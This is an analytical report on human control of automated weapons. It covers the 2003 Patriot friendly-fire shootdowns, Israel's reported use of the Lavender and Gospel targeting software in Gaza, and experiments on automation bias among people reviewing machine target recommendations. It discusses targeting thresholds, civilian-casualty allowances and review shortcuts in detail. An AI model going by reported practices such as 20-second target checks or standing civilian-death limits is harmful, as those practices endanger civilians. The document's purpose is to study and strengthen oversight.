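During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers defended troops and bases with Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system that could already fire by itself while soldiers monitored it. Within two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Britain and the United States both investigated, so the public knows more about these mistakes than about most such mistakes, although some facts are still in dispute.

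### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where two soldiers sit at screens. The computer tracks each object the radar detects and uses its flight profile and other characteristics to classify it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The system also sends a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query, which equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If no answer comes, the computer is more likely to classify the object as hostile. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the soldiers see the object only as an icon moving across a digital map.

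*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of firing. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under current US definitions. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, mainly criticises the automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

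The manufacturer adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army believed it had done very well. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation, told CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported between two and four interceptions out of 44.

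In 2003, a Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what looked like a missile homing on its radar. CBS News reported that the operator had only seconds to override the machine for a ballistic missile. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound travels about a kilometre every second, so it covers much of the available distance during even a short check.

### The British Tornado

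At 2.48 am on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The system queried the track and received no reply, and the crew fired. The interceptor instantly killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. Patriot units had no orders to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The summary says the crew launched the interceptor but does not specify the battery's mode.

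The board found several contributory causes. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a bomber coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it.

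The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was working without its usual links to headquarters. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the crew could then identify aircraft only by one encrypted IFF code, and that the relay was too slow for checking a track during the emergency. But headquarters could have used the same relay earlier to tell the crew to narrow the computer's criteria by hand.

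The board also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute may therefore have been long enough to prevent the accident. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. Waiting would also have been frightening, because the crew believed the missile was about to hit them.

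### The American F-16

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported no American casualties. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have mistaken the Patriot for an Iraqi system.

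It is unclear what the battery's screens showed or what its crew was doing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed, without giving a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, told CBS News that people there had thought the F-16's missile was a mortar attack, so the story may be a garbled account of that mistake.

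Other pilots also feared the Patriot. A history of the war quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* describes allied crews manoeuvring hard and calling radar control planes to make a Patriot battery break its lock on their aircraft.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shooting, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. Hawley writes that the commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system could fire.

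On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported the missile and concluded that it was heading towards the battery's own position. According to the official summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" of the threat.

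The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for a launch. But the battery was in automatic mode, so as soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired two interceptors at the supposed missile, killing White.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Either way, the standby rule meant that the order to ready the launchers was the real decision to fire, and the director gave it thinking that decision was still to come. The Washington Post reported that the command centre had ordered a launch. But according to the investigation report quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", which is closer to Hawley's account.

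Accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and that the interceptor's seeker then found the jet nearby. If Hawley is right, the two batteries may have confirmed each other's report because interference had affected both.

In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) reports seeing false missile tracks on Patriot screens in Kuwait for weeks before the invasion. Unnamed Army sources also told him that at a third battery, about 100 miles to the south, the other jet in White's flight suddenly changed from an unknown object to a missile on the screen. That battery had orders to launch too, but its officers held fire to examine the flight data. At the front, an operator could have opened a display showing whether the target was flying as fast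 as a missile, but nobody looked before the interceptors launched. The same sources said none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators may never establish exactly what happened.

Nobody appears to have been punished for either shooting. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence by the crew. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. He thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

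### Why the crews trusted the screen

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, and the board put the ratio of friendly to hostile objects at about 4,000 to 1. The Army had set Patriot up for heavy missile attacks, with a largely automatic procedure and operators who trusted the software.

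Friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles that even rare errors were dangerous. If, for illustration, each sortie had a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing on a screen as a missile, about eight friendly aircraft would have appeared that way during the war, compared with nine real missiles. Nearly half of the missile symbols would then have represented friendly aircraft, although the system had classified 99.98% of friendly flights correctly. False tracks caused by interference would have made the symbol even less reliable.

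The Army had plenty of warning. CBS News reported friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, including one in which a Patriot would have shot down four F-16s. An internal Army report cited by Riggs found that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

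In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against trusting automation too much. The Army reduced Patriot crews' training and experience instead of preparing them better to supervise the system. An Army board later criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Supervising an automatic weapon is hard even with good training, because operators may have nothing to do for hours and then have to understand an unfamiliar situation in seconds. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

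Riggs reports that on the day after White's death, the same battery's radar displayed 15 missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. Their decision probably saved friendly aircraft, though it could have been disastrous if one of the 15 missiles had been real.

### Hold, tight and free

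Air defenders already adjust permission to fire by setting a "weapons control status". Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. "Weapons tight" lets them fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. "Weapons free" lets them fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. U.S. Air Force doctrine lets air defence commanders delegate authority over this status to lower levels.

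The main difference between "tight" and "free" is that a crew may fire at an unidentified object under "free" but not under "tight". A commander can choose "free" where any unknown object is almost certainly hostile, and "tight" when many friendly aircraft are flying. The commander can change the status with a two-word radio order, without new software.

Something similar could work for other autonomous weapons. On an empty stretch of the front, "free" might let the captain's loitering munition attack any launcher it recognised, while "tight" would require an operator to confirm each target near a village. If refugees appeared, she could order "hold". A munition that might lose its radio link would need a safe default setting.

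The incidents also reveal weaknesses in the existing system. Riggs saw no change to the rules of engagement despite the repeated false tracks, and reported that Patriot units stayed on "weapons free". He took this to mean that a battalion could launch without higher approval, although who may authorise a shot is a separate question. Even "weapons hold" permits self-defence, so it would not by itself have saved the Tornado. "Weapons tight" requires positive identification, but if a crew treats the computer's symbol as that identification, a misclassified aircraft is no better protected than under "weapons free".

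### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, began requiring the batteries to get its permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

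The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions, repairing the encrypted IFF system, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. In Britain, the senior commander who reviewed the inquiry called for a cockpit warning of every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

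The Army's reforms after the shootings seem to have helped only partly. The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. But he found that training had not become much longer and that soldiers still left the job before they were really proficient. Similar mistakes still happened during tests of new software, particularly when a test departed from the script.

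Hawley wants crews to practise difficult cases until they learn when to trust the machine, and he wants developers to test prototypes with skilled operators early enough to change the design. He still accepts automatic fire against mass missile attacks.

Pressure to respond quickly has continued. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* predicts that AI will help crews tell threats apart, and calls for rules that let them respond faster to aircraft and cruise missiles as well as ballistic missiles. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reported that in December 2024 an American cruiser in the Red Sea shot down a US Navy F/A-18, whose two aviators ejected safely, and narrowly missed another. The cruiser belonged to another service and used a different weapon, so the case does not show whether the Army's reforms worked, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up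 Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also found some systemic causes.

### How far the comparison goes

Like the crew of a warship under missile attack, a Patriot crew may have only seconds to respond. This is a strong argument for automatic fire, but it does not apply to a search for a rocket launcher in a town. In 2003, holding fire could also have been as deadly as firing by mistake, because American forces expected missiles with chemical warheads.

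Air defence also usually puts few civilians at risk, but there have been exceptions. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the shooting down of airliners over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Everyone on board the three aircraft died. A rule that allows automatic fire only where civilians are absent has to consider civilian aircraft as well as people on the ground.

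Patriot's task was in one respect easier than that of a weapon searching a town, because friendly aircraft carried equipment designed to identify them to the battery and planners could arrange their routes in advance. Civilians carry no such equipment, and nobody can plan their movements for them.

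## Israel's use of target-recommendation software in Gaza

The most detailed account of how Israel used software to choose people to bomb in Gaza is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used the software in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023.

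The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the army knew that about 10% of these identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and processing dozens a day, mostly just checking that the person was a man. Two officers alleged that early rules allowed strikes that would probably kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. The army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a top commander, according to a summary of the investigation in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*.

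The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute to decide because a missile seemed to be coming at them. The Israeli officers said they spent less time than that on each person, although the army set their pace and would bomb these people later, usually at home and at night.

### From data to a bomb

Israel used two main systems, both for decision support. According to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender helps to build files on people. Their data include intercepted communications, surveillance, open sources and the movements of individuals and groups, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank.

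The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explained Lavender's scoring in an interview, *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026). Developers train the software on people whom the army believes to be militants and on a much larger number of unclassified people. The software looks for patterns that the suspected militants share, then gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group or be close to one. Somebody sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

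The choice of threshold strongly affects how many civilians are listed as targets. In an invented example, 1,000 people score above 90, including 50 civilians, and another 1,000 score between 80 and 90, including 200 civilians. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 doubles the number of people on the list but raises the number of civilians fivefold, from 50 to 250.

In Abraham's account, an officer then made the 20-second check, and other software linked the person to a family home. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One source told Abraham that officers entered hundreds of targets and waited to see whom they could kill.

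The Gospel had earlier sped up the selection of buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that staff had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the machine produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures count proposed targets, not strikes. In *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), an officer who worked in the targeting division told +972 Magazine that staff followed a checklist, had "no time to delve deep into the target", and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Five sources said that the file on each private home listed how many civilians an attack would probably kill.

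### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. In an explanation published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) called it "completely false" that AI selects targets autonomously or that the army uses these tools to strike in breach of international law.

According to the IDF, binding procedures require a trained and authorised analyst to identify every target. When the Gospel suggests a building, the analyst must independently examine the intelligence behind the suggestion and any other relevant information. The analyst then decides whether the building meets the legal definition of a military objective, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the conclusion.

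An operational commander orders the strike after hearing from specialists and considering legal and humanitarian questions. The procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each strike, and they forbid strikes on whole categories of target without such an assessment.

The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says that staff regularly update the database and verify the data. It also says that the database is not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack, and that being listed in it is never enough to make someone a target. The IDF argues that the tools reduce mistakes by showing analysts more of the relevant information, and that without them analysts would struggle to search everything the army collects on tens of thousands of militants who hide among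 civilians.

Abraham's sources agreed with part of this, saying that Hamas had deliberately run tunnels under hospitals and schools and that its fighters travelled in ambulances.

### How far the accounts conflict

Both the officers and the IDF say that a person approved each target Lavender recommended, but they disagree about what that person did. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe how they worked in the first weeks of the war. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris that tries to reconcile the two accounts, suggests that the tools could have been a useful start if the army had assigned enough analysts to investigate each recommendation.

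Some of the contradictions are too direct to explain this way. The officers said the army gave them sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, and that it set standing limits on civilian deaths based on the target's rank. The IDF says it permits neither. It could support its case by publishing how long analysts spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected, but its explanation includes neither figure.

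In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers. One said the army had approved a strike that it expected to kill about 500 people. Sada El-Balad's *الخوارزميات تقتل.. فيلم نازا يفتح ملف جرائم الذكاء الاصطناعي في غزة* reports that the military called the figure baseless, and that a senior officer told the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth the numbers are in the dozens, depending on the target. In Jewish News' *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel*, the military's spokesman, Effie Defrin, called the claims in the film's promotional material false and distorted, and asked to see the whole film so that the IDF could answer each allegation. The military also objects that nobody can verify who the witnesses are or what they did, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary wins Special Jury Prize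 in Venice with Gaza war claims*.

The film provides little independent support for the 2024 investigation, because Abraham made both. Testimony that Yaniv Kubovich gathered for the newspaper Haaretz in October 2026 is more useful. Four soldiers from intelligence and drone units told him that the army had relaxed its rules on whom it would strike and how many civilians it would kill in doing so.

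The claims therefore deserve different degrees of confidence. Both sides accept that the tools exist and that people approved the targets. Several witnesses told two reporters about looser limits on civilian deaths. The 10% error rate has much weaker support, because nobody outside the army has audited it. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

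### Errors in the recommendations

If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications that described linking someone to an armed group through their contacts, shared chat groups, or frequent changes of phone or address, but it cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs are not public. Families in Gaza who had fled their homes would also have moved repeatedly and borrowed each other's phones, so the war could have made many civilians look more suspicious by these measures.

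The army also knew least about the junior Hamas members it now wanted to find. Arab 48's *سياسة النيران الإسرائيلية في حرب غزة* (2026), which relays the Haaretz testimony, reports that about a year before the war military intelligence recommended that the army stop following anyone below the rank of brigade commander. A soldier responsible for Hamas targets said he and his colleagues had to start almost from zero on 7 October. If so, some of the data on junior members was old or hastily collected.

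Mistakes of this kind can persist. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign that anyone corrected the model while it was in use. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile article from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, makes a more serious allegation. Relaying a later +972 investigation, it reports that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the software had marked them. If that is true, no one could tell from the army's own records how often the software was wrong.

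Even a correctly identified target can be absent when the bomb falls. On 10 October 2023, Israel bombed an apartment building in Gaza City and killed 40 people. +972 Magazine reported that Amnesty International found a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. It is not known whether software recommended the building as a target.

### Hurried checks

A reviewer could catch many of these errors, but probably not by checking only that the target is male. That check cannot detect a man who borrowed his cousin's phone. If 10 of every 100 people on the list are civilians and two of those ten are women, the check removes the two women and leaves eight civilians among the remaining 98 people.

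Officers did not always check even that much. "We didn't go through them one by one," one said, in a quotation that SiliconANGLE (2024) reproduced. Another told +972 that, to save time, the army sometimes bombed based on a rough mobile-phone location when a little more work would have located the target more precisely. According to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, another summary of the Haaretz report, the targeting directorate took in reservists who had never worked in intelligence and marked people who had merely displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook.

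At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A full hour for each name would take 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days. Kochavi said the targeting division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. They had other work, and somebody would still have had to confirm each person's location just before a strike, but the army seems to have been able to check the names properly. Proper checks would have slowed the list's growth while the army was striking more than 400 targets a day, a total of 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war.

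Speed has military value, since a militant whom the army leaves alone for a month may kill soldiers in that time. But the reported checks were so short that they removed most of the benefit of having a reviewer.

### The harm that commanders accepted

Some deaths in Gaza would have happened even if nobody had made a mistake. On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft dropped 2,000-pound bombs on the Jabalia refugee camp to kill a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari. Two soldiers who spoke to Haaretz said that the army knew he was in a tunnel under one of several occupied buildings but not which one, so it decided to bring them all down. It did not order an evacuation because he might have escaped. The planners expected the strike to kill or wound about 100 people, and the chief of staff approved it. One of the soldiers said that the army later put the death toll at around 250.

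Better intelligence about the tunnel might have saved some of those people. But the army had identified the right man, and the most senior officer in the country reviewed the strike knowing that it would probably kill or injure about 100 people. More accurate target software would still have identified Biari, and a more careful reviewer would have found the same families in the same buildings. Only a commander who considered that number of casualties too high could have prevented the attack.

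The army made similar choices when striking much less important people. A source who worked in targeting told +972 that under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack every target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths in its file. Three sources told Abraham that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, and one explained that you don't want to waste expensive bombs on "unimportant people".

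A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of where to attack can affect civilian deaths. Suppose the army bombs 100 men marked as targets in their homes, killing an average of five bystanders each time, and ten of the men turn out to be civilians. The strikes kill 510 civilians. If perfect software or a perfect reviewer removes those ten men from the list, the other 90 strikes still kill 450 civilians. If the ten stay on the list but the army attacks all 100 men away from home, killing an average of one bystander each time, 110 civilians die.

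The army might sometimes have been able to wait until a militant left home before striking him. A program that can detect when a man comes home can presumably also detect when he leaves, and the duty of precautions requires attackers to consider whether striking at a different time would spare civilians. Abraham's sources said the army preferred to strike homes because it could find people there more easily. Waiting would therefore have let some militants escape, though it would also have spared many families.

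Israel decided without software how much risk to civilians it would accept in two earlier strikes on Hamas leaders. In 2002 it killed Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's armed wing, with a one-ton bomb that killed 16 other people, 11 of them children. After the outcry, it used a quarter-ton bomb to attack a meeting of Hamas leaders in 2003 to protect the other people in the building, and the leaders escaped.

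Under the rule of proportionality, killing a commander who is directing an attack can justify more civilian harm than killing a driver, so a standing number of acceptable civilian deaths is dangerous. The American cut-off value limits what a commander may approve, but if an order to accept five deaths works as permission, nobody has to ask whether killing a particular militant justifies them. The IDF says its commanders always ask this. If they do, either they judged many of the reported strikes proportionate, which is a disagreement about values and law, or the witnesses are wrong about what the army expected.

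### What doctrine would need besides approval

A rule requiring a person to approve every strike would have changed almost nothing in Gaza, because people already approved each one. To make a difference, doctrine would have to specify what approval involves.

The simplest addition to the review process is a minimum time for checking each recommended target, though a reviewer can spend that time doing something else. The requirement would work better if the reviewer also had to record the evidence that the person is a fighter and when someone last confirmed it.

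A reviewer's reason for adding a person to the target list should rest on evidence that the software did not use. Human Rights Watch recommends that the army make no targeting decision solely on the basis of such tools, and the IDF says it already follows this rule. Doctrine could make the rule stricter by defining what counts as independent evidence. Lavender combines so many sources that even a recent drone picture or an informant's report should count only if the software had not already processed it. The person should stay off the list if there is no such evidence.

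Limiting the number of targets each person reviews would prevent the volume of software recommendations from determining how quickly they work. At half an hour per check, one person can review 16 targets in an eight-hour shift, so 100 recommendations a day require seven reviewers. If the software produces 200, nearly half have to wait unless the army trains more reviewers. Supervisors could also add some known civilians to the list and count how many each reviewer rejects, instead of rewarding staff for the number of targets they produce.

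None of these rules limits the civilian harm that a commander may knowingly accept. To limit it, doctrine could use any figure for expected civilian deaths as the American rules do, to determine when someone more senior must decide on a strike. An expected death toll below that figure would not in itself permit the strike. For each strike, the commander would record what killing the targeted person should achieve, how many civilians would probably die, and why the army could not attack at another time or with a smaller bomb. Any order raising the figure would name the person who signed it and expire after a few days unless that person renewed it.

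Commanders could still renew it every week, and a written record helps only if somebody investigates. TRT Haber reported that by August 2026 Israel had examined about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had stood trial.

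## Experiments on people who judge a machine's targets

A rule that a person must check every target helps only if that person will stick to their own judgement when it conflicts with the machine's advice. It is hard to tell from wars whether people do this, because nobody knows what the Patriot crews of 2003, or the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a name, would have decided without a computer's suggestion. In an experiment, researchers can control the advice and count the mistakes.

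Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students and then, online, with 423 American volunteers. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers told them that letting enemies escape would also lead to civilian deaths, so never firing would not keep civilians safe.

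In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemy fighters, and four with a tilde, meaning civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When introducing itself, the robot had said it could process such images but could make mistakes. It did not actually process them, and it disagreed at random in half the rounds.

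When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online volunteers 67.3%. When it agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time and the volunteers' 65.0%, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. After it disagreed, the students' accuracy fell to 53.8% and the volunteers' to 41.3%, which is worse than chance.

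The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred to a projection about as often as to a life-sized machine in the room, and volunteers deferred to a plain text box 65.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. Participants' confidence in their first answer seems to have mattered more. Students who deferred had been about 49% confident, and those who did not had been about 66% confident. Participants were also less willing to change their minds if they had first judged the people in the picture to be civilians, which gives civilians a little protection.

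Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is fair but needs some qualification. Someone who is right 70% of the time and believes an adviser is right 90% of the time should defer when they disagree, because the adviser will then be right in almost four cases out of five. Participants could not look at the marked photograph again, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct. Their only clue that the robot was unreliable was that it disagreed with them in six of the 12 rounds, whereas a perfect robot would have disagreed with the average student in three or four, and they could easily have missed that difference.

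The volunteers' mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was good at the task. They rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. An officer could easily make the same assumption about a new model that gives recommendations.

### Why a reviewer who defers adds little

An invented example shows what deference costs. Suppose that software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who judges each one independently and catches 70% of the errors lets 30 through. If the same reviewer simply follows the machine in 60% of cases, they really examine only 40 of the wrong targets. They catch 28 of those, and 72 get through. In general:

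wrong targets let through = wrong recommendations × [1 − share caught when checking × (1 − share followed without checking)]

Making the reviewer more skilled does not help much. If they still follow the machine in 60% of cases but catch 90% of the errors they look for, 64 wrong targets get through. If they follow it in only 30% of cases, with no improvement in skill, 51 get through. The paperwork looks the same in every case, because a person has approved each target.

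Reviewers can also defer to the machine after a proper check, as participants did in the robot experiment. Suppose the reviewer spots 70 of the 100 errors, then changes their mind as often as Holbrook's participants did. Between 71 and 77 wrong targets would get through instead of 30, even though the reviewer had done nearly all the work of an independent check.

### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

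Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory, but an analyst usually has a picture to look at. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn report a test closer to that situation. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. Each person made ten identifications, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each.

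In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. People changed their answer in 23% of these rounds. About half of the random advice must have agreed with their first answer, so the rate when the adviser disagreed may have been nearly twice as high.

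Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI into one index. People at the bottom of the index switched to the AI's answer about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and dropped to 16% at the top. Their explanation is that complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little overestimate both AI and their own understanding of it, and people who know a lot can tell when to question it.

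The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small and the top of the curve is probably based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1, and only 25 people answered both factual questions correctly. Switching was also not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn do report that among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI used its advice more accurately.

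People who were less skilled at the task also switched to the AI's answer more often. Those who got no practice aircraft right switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

### Cadets and military personnel

In May 2025, researchers gave the same aircraft task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which everyone could check the advice against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey respondents in 9.0%.

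Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the figures are about 8% and 18% after adjusting for skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI. At the cadets' rate, the invented reviewer would let through about 36 wrong targets instead of 72. The true number might be slightly higher, because the rate includes trials in which a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change.

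The cadets also paid attention to the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been through extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference.

The cadets' better results may not be due to their West Point training. They had chosen a military career, knew more about AI and were much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with the public's 52%. They also answered in 2025, three years after the public. Statistical adjustment can remove some of these differences but not all, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

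They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. An American warship shot down an airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988 after, by their account, the ship's crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

But the 45% figure probably exaggerates aversion. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the person switched answers. Their comparison covers 516 cadet trials, close to the roughly 524 we would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions). If they did include every such round, they counted a cadet who was right from the start, and whose AI agreed, as having rejected correct advice.

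For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real military targeting system and ran two experiments with a much larger military group, 2,015 Israeli personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

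This is the best evidence so far against the idea that officers approve whatever a machine proposes. But officers can approve fewer targets from a machine than from colleagues and still approve the wrong ones. Suppose that 60% of the recommendations from each source are sound, and that officers approve 80% of their colleagues' recommendations and 70% of the software's. They would be more averse to the software than to their colleagues, but would still approve too many of its targets.

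Participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to a reader's summary of the paper posted under the abstract on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

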